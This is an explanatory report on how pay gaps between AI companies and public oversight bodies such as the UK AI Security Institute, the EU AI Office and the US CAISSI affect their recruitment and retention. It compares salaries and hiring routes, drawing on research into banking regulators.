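# The regulator pay gap and the staffing of AI oversight bodies

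## How a pay gap drains a regulator of expertise

The regulator pay gap is the difference between what a public oversight body pays an employee and what the firms it oversees would pay the same person. An AI oversight body is any public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI developers, whether or not it has legal powers over them. These bodies need people who understand how advanced models work, and the companies that build those models want to hire the same people.

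The pay gap harms a regulator mainly through expertise drain, the loss of skilled people to better-paid employers. This includes people who never apply as well as those who resign, so a body with low staff turnover may still suffer from it. The drain widens the expertise asymmetry between the regulator and the firm it oversees, which understands its own technology better. Some asymmetry is unavoidable because the firm built the product. The movement of people between an oversight body and the firms it oversees, called the revolving door, can bring expertise into government as well as take it out.

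Three bodies show the range of arrangements for AI oversight. The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It researches and tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand one over. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. The Prime Minister then broke up that department and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government.

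The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It is the only one of the three with a regulator's legal powers, which include demanding information from developers and evaluating their models.

The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It writes testing guidance, such as the draft it released for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and has tested companies' models under voluntary agreements.

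### Why the most skilled people go to industry

These AI oversight bodies are too new to have a long record of staff joining and leaving, but banking regulators have one. Economists have modelled how people choose between working for a regulator and working for a bank, and have traced the careers of people who made that choice.

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) presents a model in which banks get the better workers even if the regulator is not poor. Workers have either high or low skill and choose between a bank and a financial regulator. A worker's skill is their chance of succeeding at a task, which is the same in both jobs. A banker succeeds when a project is profitable, and a regulator succeeds when an investigation establishes whether a banker misbehaved. Banks compete for staff until they pay each worker all the profit that worker is expected to bring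 in, while regulators try to get as many successful investigations as they can from a fixed budget.

The result depends on the assumption that people get something besides money from working as a regulator, such as a sense of public duty, enjoyment of power, or training that is useful later. Bond and Glode give this benefit the same value for everyone, whatever their skill. Bankers also have a hidden benefit, the occasional chance to profit from misconduct, but in the case Bond and Glode treat as normal for finance, it is worth less than the benefit of regulatory work.

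A bank pays a worker *qp*, where *p* is the profit on a successful project and *q* is the worker's chance of success. A regulator can recruit the same worker for *qp* − *d*, where *d* is the value of public work after subtracting the expected gains from misconduct. The discount *d* is the same amount of money for every worker, so it is a larger share of a low salary than of a high one.

Bond and Glode give an example in which a successful project earns 300 and workers value public work at 50. High-skill workers succeed two times in three and low-skill workers one time in three, so banks pay them 200 and 100. The regulator needs to offer only 150 and 50. It would pay a high-skill worker three times as much as a low-skill one for twice the output, so each successful investigation would cost it 225 with high-skill workers and 150 with low-skill workers. A regulator watching its budget therefore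 hires low-skill workers first, and hires high-skill workers only if it runs out of low-skill ones and still has money to spend. Bond and Glode conclude that the more attractive job ends up with the less skilled staff.

Average salaries are a poor guide to the pay gap. With the same numbers, a regulator that employs only low-skill workers pays them 50. The best-paid bankers earn 200, but the regulator's staff would earn only 100 at a bank.

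In Bond and Glode's model, this allocation is efficient in the restricted sense that a planner with the same regulatory budget could not make everyone better off. Raising pay without raising the budget would mean fewer investigations. This result assumes that numbers can substitute for skill, so that two people who each succeed one time in three are as good as one who succeeds two times in three. That may be reasonable for routine bank examinations, but it is much less plausible for evaluating a new AI model, where only a few specialists might know how to look for a dangerous behaviour and ten weaker evaluators could all miss it. If so, an AI oversight body has a better reason to pay for the most skilled people than the regulator in the model does.

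The evidence for the central assumption is also thin. Bond and Glode cite remarks by individual regulators and a large literature on motivation in public-sector jobs generally, but they knew of no systematic evidence on what motivates financial regulators.

### Booms and mid-career exits

A boom makes banking projects more profitable, and banks pass the gain on in wages. The regulator must then pay more for each recruit, so on a fixed budget it employs fewer people. Bond and Glode show that the workers who move to banks are the regulator's most skilled. A cut in the regulator's budget has the same effect.

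Enforcement weakens because there are more bankers to watch and the remaining regulators are fewer and, on average, less able. This can reinforce itself, because weaker enforcement makes misconduct more rewarding, which makes banking more attractive and forces regulators to offer still higher pay. As a result, the model sometimes has more than one stable outcome, and two countries with similar regulatory budgets could end up with very different levels of misconduct. A small budget cut could also move a country from the better outcome to the worse one.

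To explain mid-career departures, Bond and Glode extend the model to two periods of working life and treat training as the benefit of public work. In this version, less skilled workers start at the regulator because they can learn there. Those who learn become more valuable to banks, and they have already received the training that made the lower salary worth accepting. They leave, and the regulator keeps the people who learned least.

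### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a public body pays everyone £145,000 a year, and each person values public work at a further £75,000. An AI lab pays £40,000 multiplied by a skill score from 1 to 10. The public job is worth £220,000 to each person, and the lab pays more than that to anyone who scores above 5.5, so those people go to the lab and the rest choose the public body.

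If lab pay rises by half, to £60,000 per point, the cutoff falls to about 3.7. A candidate at 5.5 can then earn £330,000 at the lab. Motivation still offsets only £75,000 of that, so the public body must pay £255,000 to bring the cutoff back to 5.5. A 50% rise at the lab therefore requires a 76% rise at the public body, because the sense of mission that lets a public employer pay less does not grow with market pay.

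A cutoff this sharp is unrealistic, because people differ in how much they care about public work. Suppose instead that at every skill level, nine in ten people value public work at £50,000 and one in ten at £300,000, which keeps the average at £75,000. The table gives the highest skill score at which each group still chooses the public body.

| Public pay | Lab pay per point of skill | Everyone at £75,000 | Nine in ten, at £50,000 | One in ten, at £300,000 |
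|---|---|---|---|---|
| £145,000 | £40,000 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 10 (all of them) |
| £145,000 | £60,000 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| £255,000 | £60,000 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 9.3 |

At the starting salaries, the body recruits a tenth of the most skilled people in the country while paying them little more than a third of what the lab would. The AI Security Institute (AISI) may be a real case of this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, and its technical staff includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

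The second row is the worrying one because when lab pay rises, the body loses all its staff with a score above 7.4, whom it cannot replace. Strong motivation keeps the highest-scoring staff longer, but they still leave if lab pay rises enough.

### What bank regulators' careers show

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) measured these movements in the United States in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. Ordinary labour surveys included too few financial examiners to be useful. The Current Population Survey covered about 60,000 households but provided only about 15 matched observations of public-sector financial examiners a year. They therefore used CVs from a large professional networking website, collecting the profile of anyone who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the three other federal banking agencies or a state banking department. After removing duplicates, they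 had 34,064 people, with careers covering about 25 years. They also built a comparison group of people who had worked at the same private firms but never for a regulator.

The flows followed the economy much as Bond and Glode's model predicts. Net movement into regulation fell sharply in good times and often turned negative, mainly because more regulators left for private jobs, then recovered in bad times. Regulatory agencies also gained more staff in states and years where banks were less profitable, had more bad loans or failed more often.

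Retention worsened over the period. About 88% of the people who started in regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner because more of them moved to the private sector, while senior staff stayed longer. This pattern is consistent with the most able staff leaving once they have learned the job.

The data give less support to the model's prediction that booms disproportionately draw away the most skilled staff. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated staff left sooner in general, but they found no significant difference between more and less educated staff in how strongly they responded to the business cycle. Education is a crude measure of skill, so the prediction may still be right, but it rests more on theory than the broader claim that booms draw staff away. Average flows between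 regulators and the private sector were also less than half the rate of job changes within the private sector, so the scale of the movement should not be overstated.

### Two explanations of the revolving door

The effect of this movement on regulation depends on why firms hire former officials. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, officials go easy on firms they hope to work for later. Under the regulatory schooling hypothesis, firms hire officials for their knowledge of the rules, which gives officials a reason to favour complex rules. The harm would then be needless complexity rather than lax enforcement. A more benign view is that the prospect of a good job afterwards helps agencies recruit able people.

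Lucca and colleagues looked for signs of both explanations in the timing of departures. If firms reward leniency, fewer regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. If firms pay for knowledge of the rules, more people should enter regulation during strict periods to learn them, and more should leave to sell what they know. They measured strictness by the most severe formal actions in each state and year, such as cease-and-desist orders and the termination of a bank's deposit insurance.

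Both inflows and outflows were higher when enforcement was more intense, though outflows rose much less. The pattern held across states within the same year, so the national economy alone does not explain it. It fits the regulatory schooling hypothesis and is evidence against quid pro quo.

That still falls short of showing that officials do not trade leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve to some extent". It uses aggregate flows, which could hide individual bargains, and it counts enforcement actions, not complex rules. Studies that follow individual officials' decisions are better suited to detecting favours.

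CVs that people choose to post over-represent those who want recruiters to find them, who are presumably readier than their colleagues to leave. About 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who do not supervise banks. The fall in retention may also be partly an artefact, because someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1988 could easily have dropped the job from a CV written twenty years later, whereas a recent starter would probably still list it. The study shows that people leave when banks are doing well. It is reasonable to infer that the pay gap widens at those times, but Lucca and colleagues did not measure it, because CVs do not give salaries.

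### What may differ in AI

AI companies pay their technical staff partly in shares or rights to shares, so employees' pay rises with the company's valuation without anyone renegotiating a contract. Public salaries don't rise this way, so the gap can widen faster than a government can revise its pay. Equity also discourages moves into government, because employees who leave early usually give up shares that have not yet vested. In a slump, equity loses value and a secure public salary looks better.

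Frontier AI also has very few employers. This need not hold wages down, since in Bond and Glode's model two competing banks are enough to bid pay up to its full value, but it matters more for the revolving door. American bank examiners can move to any of thousands of banks, most of which they have never inspected, whereas evaluators of frontier models who go into industry have a good chance of joining a company whose models they have tested. That makes a quid pro quo easier to arrange and harder to rule out. Regulatory schooling seems a weaker force at a body like AISI, which has no rulebook to teach. Its staff learn how to test models, a skill the labs also need.

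Technical knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that the UK must "constantly refresh capabilities at the frontier of AI development". Bank regulators have good reason to value long service, but it is worth less if an evaluator's methods are out of date in two years. A steady exchange of people with industry might then serve a public body better than high retention. But Bond and Glode's recruits accept low pay because the regulator is a good place to learn. If the newest techniques exist only inside the companies, researchers could fall behind while working in government, and public work would lose part of the benefit that offsets its lower pay.

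Evaluators without legal powers depend on companies for access to the models they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading US labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but higher salaries would not have helped AISI's staff test those models in the meantime. A body that loses access may also find it harder to keep its best people, because early sight of unreleased models is one of the few things it can offer researchers that most private employers cannot. Losing those people may in turn make cooperation harder to get, since companies have more reason to share models with testers who find real faults.

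Legal powers would make evaluators less dependent on AI companies for access. In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in the UK's framework. Even with a right of inspection, evaluators would still need to know what to look for.

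## Measuring the gap and setting pay

To measure the regulator pay gap, an oversight body needs to compare what it and an AI company would offer the same person, at the same seniority and in the same city. Headline salaries are a poor guide because the two employers pay in different forms. On top of base salary, an AI company typically offers equity and sometimes a bonus, while a public body usually offers a better pension and sometimes an allowance.

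The simplest method is to convert each part of the pay package into a yearly amount. A share grant of £400,000 that vests over four years counts as £100,000 a year at the grant-date price. A cautious candidate would count it for less, because the shares may lose value and employees of an unlisted company may wait years to sell them. Employer pension contributions also count as pay, though they often apply to only part of the salary. The comparison should allow for tax, since candidates care about what they take home. Job security also has value, but it is hard to price, and many AI oversight jobs are temporary.

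### What AI companies pay

In April 2026, Anthropic advertised a London job developing new language models (*Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*) at £260,000 to £630,000 a year. Two undated Anthropic advertisements offered a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000, plus equity.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives a broader measure. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company's compensation costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. The average includes employees who do no research, so high pay there extends well beyond a few stars. But a small number of very large share awards can raise this average cost to the employer, and a new recruit is unlikely to be offered that much.

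A few pay packages are far larger. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited for more than $1 billion and who left after a year. No government could match such an offer, and it is a poor guide to what an ordinary evaluator could earn. Anthropic's advertised salaries are a better benchmark for AISI, though they come from one very well-funded company and other employers may pay less.

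### The AISI package

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains to applicants that the allowance is ordinary salary, which staff can spend as they like.

The highest salary in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers who work on controlling AI agents, is £145,000. It consists of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance. AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base:

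28.97% × £74,605 = £21,613

The employer pension contribution is about £21,600, or 14.9% of the £145,000 salary. Applying the 28.97% rate to the whole salary would give about £42,000 and overstate the contribution by about £20,400. With the pension included, the package costs AISI about £166,600 before payroll taxes. The contribution measures the employer's cost, while the pension's value to an employee depends on their age and how long they stay.

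The bottom of Anthropic's £260,000 to £630,000 range is 1.8 times AISI's top salary of £145,000. Counting AISI's pension contribution, and assuming Anthropic makes none, lowers the ratio to about 1.6. Tax also narrows the gap slightly. At UK rates for 2026–27, ignoring employees' own pension contributions, someone on £145,000 takes home about £88,600 and someone on £260,000 about £149,600, or 1.7 times as much. Equity would widen the gap.

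Most recruits will not start at £145,000, however. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 AI Security Institute advertisement for a team studying whether overseers can still monitor advanced models, lists the full pay range, but the institute expects to hire at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000. Exceptional candidates might get Level 5, which pays £105,000 to £115,000. Anthropic's £260,000 is 2.7 times the top of Level 4. A Level 4 researcher may or may not qualify for the Anthropic job, but the skills overlap heavily, and comparing Anthropic's salary with £145,000 clearly understates the gap for many applicants.

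AISI's top salary has also stayed at £145,000. An older advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, divided this into a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. The base has since risen by £5,835, and AISI has cut the allowance by the same amount. A researcher at the top level gained about £1,700 a year in employer pension contributions but no salary. The ranges for the lower levels have not changed either. AISI is using the allowance to bring each salary up to a fixed total, so a rise in civil service base pay does not narrow the gap with industry.

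### Pay at the AI Office

The AI Office pays less. Transformer's 2025 news report *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found recent postings offering $55,000 to $120,000. These salaries are worth more than they appear because staff pay an EU tax on them instead of national income tax. The European Commission says staff may also qualify for an expatriation allowance.

To compare such a salary with a private one in Brussels, a candidate has to find the private salary with the same take-home pay. Suppose, using invented rates, that EU deductions take 25% of an €80,000 salary and Belgian deductions would take 45% of a private one. The official keeps €60,000, and a private employer would need to pay about €109,000 to match it. This 36% advantage is small next to the gap with a frontier lab.

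Most of the AI Office's difficulty comes from using one pay scale to hire from very different labour markets. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 contract posts for 2027, if the budget allows. It places AI technology specialists, including experts in model evaluation and the security of model weights, in Function Group IV, the same group as legal officers and operations specialists. A salary that attracts a good operations manager in Brussels may be far too low to attract someone who can test a frontier model.

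Senior permanent posts pay more. In November 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) put the basic salary for that post at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or €162,000 to €180,000 a year. These figures are dated, but they show that the EU scale can reach roughly the top of AISI's range. The post was still vacant when Transformer reported on the AI Office in 2025.

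### Pay at CAISSI

CAISSI's parent agency, NIST, has its own system of broad pay bands, but a federal ceiling limits what it can pay. NIST's February advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), offered $121,785 to $197,200. That maximum was 1% higher than the $195,200 maximum for an AI research scientist in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* two months earlier.

The ceiling causes the most trouble in San Francisco, where CAISSI has an office close to several of the leading labs. Federal staff there receive a supplement of 46.34% on their base pay, but the San Francisco pay table from NIST (2026) still stops at $197,200. Raising a base salary above about $134,800 therefore doesn't increase total pay. The highest band starts at $184,950, so a senior scientist in that band can gain at most another $12,250, regardless of performance.

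The table compares advertised salaries, using Transformer's 2025 exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. The jobs differ in seniority and the cities in cost of living.

| Employer | Advertised salary | In US dollars | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, 2025 postings | | $55,000–$120,000 | Exemption from national income tax, possible expatriation allowance |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base |
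| CAISSI, Frontier Assessment | | $121,785–$197,200 | Federal benefits |
| Anthropic, London research engineer | £260,000–£630,000 | $351,000–$851,000 | Equity |

AISI and CAISI have almost the same maximum salary at this exchange rate, although people often describe AISI as the body that found a way around civil service pay.

### Ways to pay more

An allowance on top of a grade, as at AISI, lets a public body raise pay for scarce skills without changing the grade. It is also cheaper than a higher base salary if it does not count towards the pension. But managers can freeze or shrink it, as AISI's unchanged totals show, so a candidate may reasonably trust it less than base pay.

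A separate pay scale covers a whole agency or profession and gives staff a clearer career path, but it raises top pay only if the pay ceiling also rises. NIST, for example, describes its system to applicants as pay for performance with flexibility to recruit and retain talent, yet its best evaluators still reach the $197,200 limit.

Governments can also make exceptions for a few critical posts. H.R. 9363, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let a federal AI centre hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive rates, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. Even exceptional federal pay has a limit. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal scales at around $250,000. It comes from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants the government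 to recruit more AI experts.

Retention payments go to people who are likely to leave. Under the general federal rules, an agency can usually pay an individual up to 25% of basic pay for staying. Someone on $197,200 could receive an extra $49,300 a year, for a total of $246,500. These payments cost less than a general pay rise because most staff do not receive them. However, they reward people for getting outside offers and do nothing to attract people who never apply.

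### The precedent of US financial regulators

The United States has already freed one group of regulators from its general pay scale. In 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan institutions collapsed, Congress allowed the federal banking agencies to set their own pay. It told them to aim for pay comparable to one another's, rather than to salaries at banks, so that they would not compete for the same examiners.

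The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, stayed on the general scale and lost staff to Wall Street and to the better-paid banking agencies. In January 2002 Congress gave it "pay parity", the power to offer pay and benefits comparable to those at the banking agencies.

Turnover did fall at the SEC, but much of the fall came too early for pay parity to explain it, before anyone had received a parity salary. In a March 2002 review of the SEC's operations, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 15% of the SEC's attorneys, accountants and examiners left in 2000. In 2001 the figure was 9%, still almost twice the rate for similar jobs across the government. The technology boom had ended by then, and private firms were presumably hiring fewer people.

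Simply comparing turnover before and after the reform would attribute some of the effect of that slump to higher pay. The years after 2002 are no easier to interpret, because the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom brought the SEC a larger budget and more prominent work. A convincing test would compare the SEC with a similar agency that faced the same job market but did not raise pay.

The effect of the 1989 reform is also hard to judge from later careers. Lucca and colleagues measured a fall in retention even though the federal agencies had gained control of their pay, but the fall might have been steeper without the reform. Their sample also included many people the reform did not affect, such as state regulators and Federal Reserve staff. The American experience shows that a government can run a separate pay scale for specialist regulators for decades, though not how many people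 the extra money kept.

### Objections to paying more

Cost is the most obvious objection to raising pay, and its strength depends on the target salary. AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, according to Transformer. If all of them earned £95,000, raising them to £260,000 would cost about £15 million a year before payroll taxes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million (£59 million). The raise would take about a quarter of AISI's budget, although around half the money would return to the Treasury through income tax and National Insurance. Paying the same 90 people Anthropic's average of $1.28 million would cost $115 million, more than AISI's budget.

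For CAISSI, a higher salary ceiling would achieve little without more money. Fifty people at the current maximum salary would use up almost all of the $10 million before CAISSI paid for benefits or computing. Fifteen experts at $250,000 each would take more than a third of it.

Higher pay for specialists can also cause resentment. At AISI, the top technical package pays 94% more than the same base salary without the allowance. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas, Moretti and colleagues (2012) told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the median for their peers became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median were no happier. An AI oversight body needs good lawyers and managers as well as researchers, so it should expect some resentment. Publishing the pay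 bands and the reasons for them, as AISI partly does in its advertisements, may make the difference easier to accept.

Critics also worry that higher salaries attract people who care less about the mission. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government programme that advertised the same jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, and they were no less motivated by public service. But *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that advertising higher earnings for community health work in Uganda discouraged the applicants who cared most about helping others.

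Neither job is much like testing frontier AI. The worry also seems weaker for AISI because a researcher who mainly wants money would still do much better at a lab. If AISI raised its top salary to £185,000, a recruit with a £260,000 offer would still give up £75,000 a year, plus any equity, so anyone who accepted that would probably have a reason other than money for joining.

The last objection is that the state cannot win a bidding war with the labs, which can raise pay again whenever they choose. Governments cannot match the labs, but AISI is too small to start a bidding war. Anthropic alone spent $1.7 billion on its staff in a single quarter, so paying 90 researchers in London more would barely affect the market. Lab pay may still keep rising for other reasons, so a regular review tied to market pay would help more than a single large rise.

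### What closing part of the gap can achieve

A pay rise that closes only part of the gap changes the decision only for people who were already close to choosing public work. Ignoring tax and equity, a candidate with a £260,000 offer from a lab and a £145,000 offer from AISI will join AISI if they value its work and conditions at more than £115,000 a year. Raising the public salary to £185,000 lowers that threshold to £75,000, so AISI gains the candidates who value its work and conditions at between £75,000 and £115,000. For a candidate with a £630,000 lab offer, the threshold falls only from £485,000 to £445,000, and few people are likely to be in that range.

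Extra money may therefore do more at Levels 4 and 5 than at the top of the scale. Raising a recruit's salary from £95,000 to £115,000 costs £20,000, and early-career researchers are less likely to have offers at the upper end of the lab range. A few very well-paid posts could still be worthwhile if, for example, one experienced evaluator can train a whole team.

A rough comparison of AISI and the AI Office fits the view that closing part of the pay gap helps. AISI pays more and built a technical team of about 90 in under two years, while Transformer found important AI Office posts empty. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, though at least one researcher, Friederike Grosse-Holz, had gone the other way. But AISI also had more than twice the starting budget, could hire people of almost any nationality and had more freedom from ordinary bureaucracy.

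CAISSI's top salary is almost the same as AISI's, which makes it a useful check. Yet it has lost staff and has no permanent director, according to ABC News, and in September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed no teams as hiring. The San Francisco job market may be part of the reason, since a given salary buys less there. But the comparison suggests that pay around $200,000 is enough only when a body also has stable leadership and enough money to fill its posts. AISI's computing power and early access to models may also be worth more to some researchers than another £20,000.

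## Choosing a hiring route

A hiring route is the legal basis on which a public body hires someone. It determines who is eligible, how quickly the body can make an offer and how long the person can stay. The normal route into most civil services is open competition, in which the employer advertises a job, assesses all applicants against the same criteria and appoints the best one. This guards against favouritism, but it often takes months, while an AI company can make the same person an offer in days. Oversight bodies have therefore looked for faster or more flexible routes.

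### Exceptions from open competition

British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. AISI asked the commission for help in 2024. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the researchers AISI wanted were used to going from application to onboarding in a week.

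The commission responded with "class approvals", which cover a type of job instead of a named person. AISI can appoint people who fit the approved description and have passed the agreed assessment, which includes several technical and behavioural interviews. The business case was that the team had to start work quickly and needed skills that the rest of government did not have. The commission allowed only a few appointments at first, then raised the limit as AISI improved its reporting. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

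The commission monitors whether AISI keeps to the conditions, and it publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. Pay Band 2 is director level, so most AISI researchers are presumably too junior to be included.

People hired without an open competition can stay only for a fixed period, which is up to two years under the commission's standard exception for temporary staff. To get a permanent post, they generally have to win an open competition. A researcher may therefore have to apply for their own job just as they become most useful. Hiring without a competition also favours people the existing staff already know, many of them from the same few labs. AISI reduces that risk by advertising many of its jobs publicly.

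The speed of the new process is unclear, because the one-week figure is what candidates expected and the commission gives no average for AISI. The commission is also describing its own scheme, so its account is better evidence of the procedure for class approvals than of their effectiveness.

### Fixed-term contracts

The AI Office recruits many of its specialists as contract agents, who work on temporary contracts and do not have to pass the competition for permanent officials. Its July 2026 call for about 40 of them offers one-year contracts that the European Commission can extend to a total of six years. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard multiple-choice test for contract staff across the EU institutions.

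Applicants register in a central database and separately tell the AI Office that they are interested. When a post becomes vacant, the office searches for the best matches and may invite them to the test or an interview. The deadline was 8 September 2026 and the posts are spread over 2027. Someone who applied on the last day would wait almost four months for a job that started on 1 January, and almost 16 months for one that started at the end of the year. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the EU has not yet settled the budget.

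Six years is long enough for an evaluator to become very good at the job, but a one-year initial contract is a weak offer to someone who would have to move to Brussels and give up unvested shares. The call is more flexible about experience. It requires at least two years of relevant work for legal officers but sets no such minimum for technology specialists, so a talented researcher just out of university could apply.

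The Commission used this route in 2024 to recruit 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in two rounds of hiring, according to Transformer. But Transformer also found that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

### Special hiring authorities in the United States

A special hiring authority is a legal power to appoint people outside the normal rules of public recruitment. The US government has many, and three are particularly relevant to CAISSI.

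Direct hire leads to an ordinary federal job, often a permanent one. An agency can use it when the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. The agency still has to advertise the post, but it can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the applicants or giving priority to military veterans. In December 2023 the office opened this route to several kinds of AI job across the government.

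Schedule A is part of the excepted service, the federal jobs outside the competitive system. It covers work for which the usual examination of candidates is impractical. Appointees can do a wide range of tasks, and how long they can stay depends on the authority used to hire them. However, the agency has to pay the whole salary because Schedule A has no way to share the cost with another employer.

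Expert and consultant appointments let an agency bring in someone from a private company, either part-time or for up to a year at first. The law bars these appointees from doing work that regular employees already do. If CAISI's own staff run its model evaluations, an outside expert could advise on how to design a test but might not be allowed to help run it.

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) found that even the expedited hiring authorities routinely take three to six months. Security clearance can add more time, since a Secret clearance typically takes several months and the highest levels can take over a year. Only US citizens can get one. Hiring managers may also lack the technical knowledge to recognise a good candidate quickly. Since October 2025, an executive order has required a committee of senior officials at each agency to approve most new hires, so even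 an agency with a special hiring authority cannot necessarily use it freely.

### Secondments

A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while another still employs them. It suits people who are willing to work in government for a year or two but do not want to give up a university post.

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. A posting can last two years and be extended to four. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. If a university pays a researcher $260,000, for example, CAISSI could reimburse $180,000 and the university could cover the other $80,000, so the researcher would take no pay cut. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, has used the same law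 for decades to bring in academics, some of them on university salaries above the federal limit.

The act excludes for-profit companies, and therefore the frontier labs. This prevents a lab from paying the salary of someone who tests its models, but it also keeps out many of the people who know those models best.

The EU has a similar arrangement for seconded national experts. They come mainly from national governments, though the Commission can also accept people from public research bodies and non-profit universities. The home employer keeps paying their salary and the Commission adds a living allowance. Secondments normally last up to four years in total. They are cheap for the AI Office, but national governments have their own AI Act authorities to staff and may not want to lend their best people.

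The British civil service can take secondees from companies and public bodies, usually for up to two years. A company secondee could bring current techniques into AISI, but would have a conflict of interest when testing models made by their employer or a competitor.

Secondees have divided loyalties even when no company is involved. They take instructions from the host but depend on their home employer for their next promotion. EU rules require experts seconded to the Commission to act solely in its interest, but this is easier to enforce for a particular decision than for someone's general outlook. Borrowing someone from another government agency avoids most commercial conflicts, and that person may already have a security clearance, but it doesn't increase the number of experts in government.

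### A reserve of outside experts

An emergency could require far more specialists than an oversight body employs. The Institute for Law & AI describes seven such scenarios, including an AI agent that spreads across computer networks and a hidden flaw in a system that runs critical infrastructure. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that the latest knowledge would still be outside government.

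Its main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose and vet experts in advance, train them together regularly and call them up in a crisis. They would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists, and would serve as special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. Because they would already be selected and vetted, the government could mobilise them within days.

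A reserve would be fairly cheap to maintain. If 100 people trained for ten days a year at an assumed $1,500 a day, their pay would total $1.5 million, not counting vetting and administration. The institute also suggests putting experts on retainer through existing government contractors, which would avoid some hiring rules.

The plan is weakest in an emergency that starts at an AI company. The company would need its best engineers just when the government called them up, and the institute acknowledges that employers may refuse to release people. Job protection does not solve this, because a reservist may agree that the company needs them more. In addition, many of the best candidates are not US citizens and could not get a security clearance.

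Reservists also could not replace permanent evaluators, because someone has to notice that a model is dangerous before anyone can declare an emergency. The reserve makes most sense as an addition to a competent permanent team that already knows which outsiders to call.

### Headcounts and budgets

AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. According to Transformer, AISI's starting budget was £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

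The AI Office's size is harder to establish because published figures count different things. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that these included over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would evaluate models under the new enforcement powers at 36 people.

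The 36 and the "over 40" probably refer to the same unit. A few people may have left between the two counts, or one count may include support staff and secondees whom the other leaves out. A New York Times report from late September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), also put the safety unit at about 40.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives a third figure: the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the 36 people in the safety unit, the unit would have had more than 70 by September. The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet started, or the 38 may be a misreported count of the existing team.

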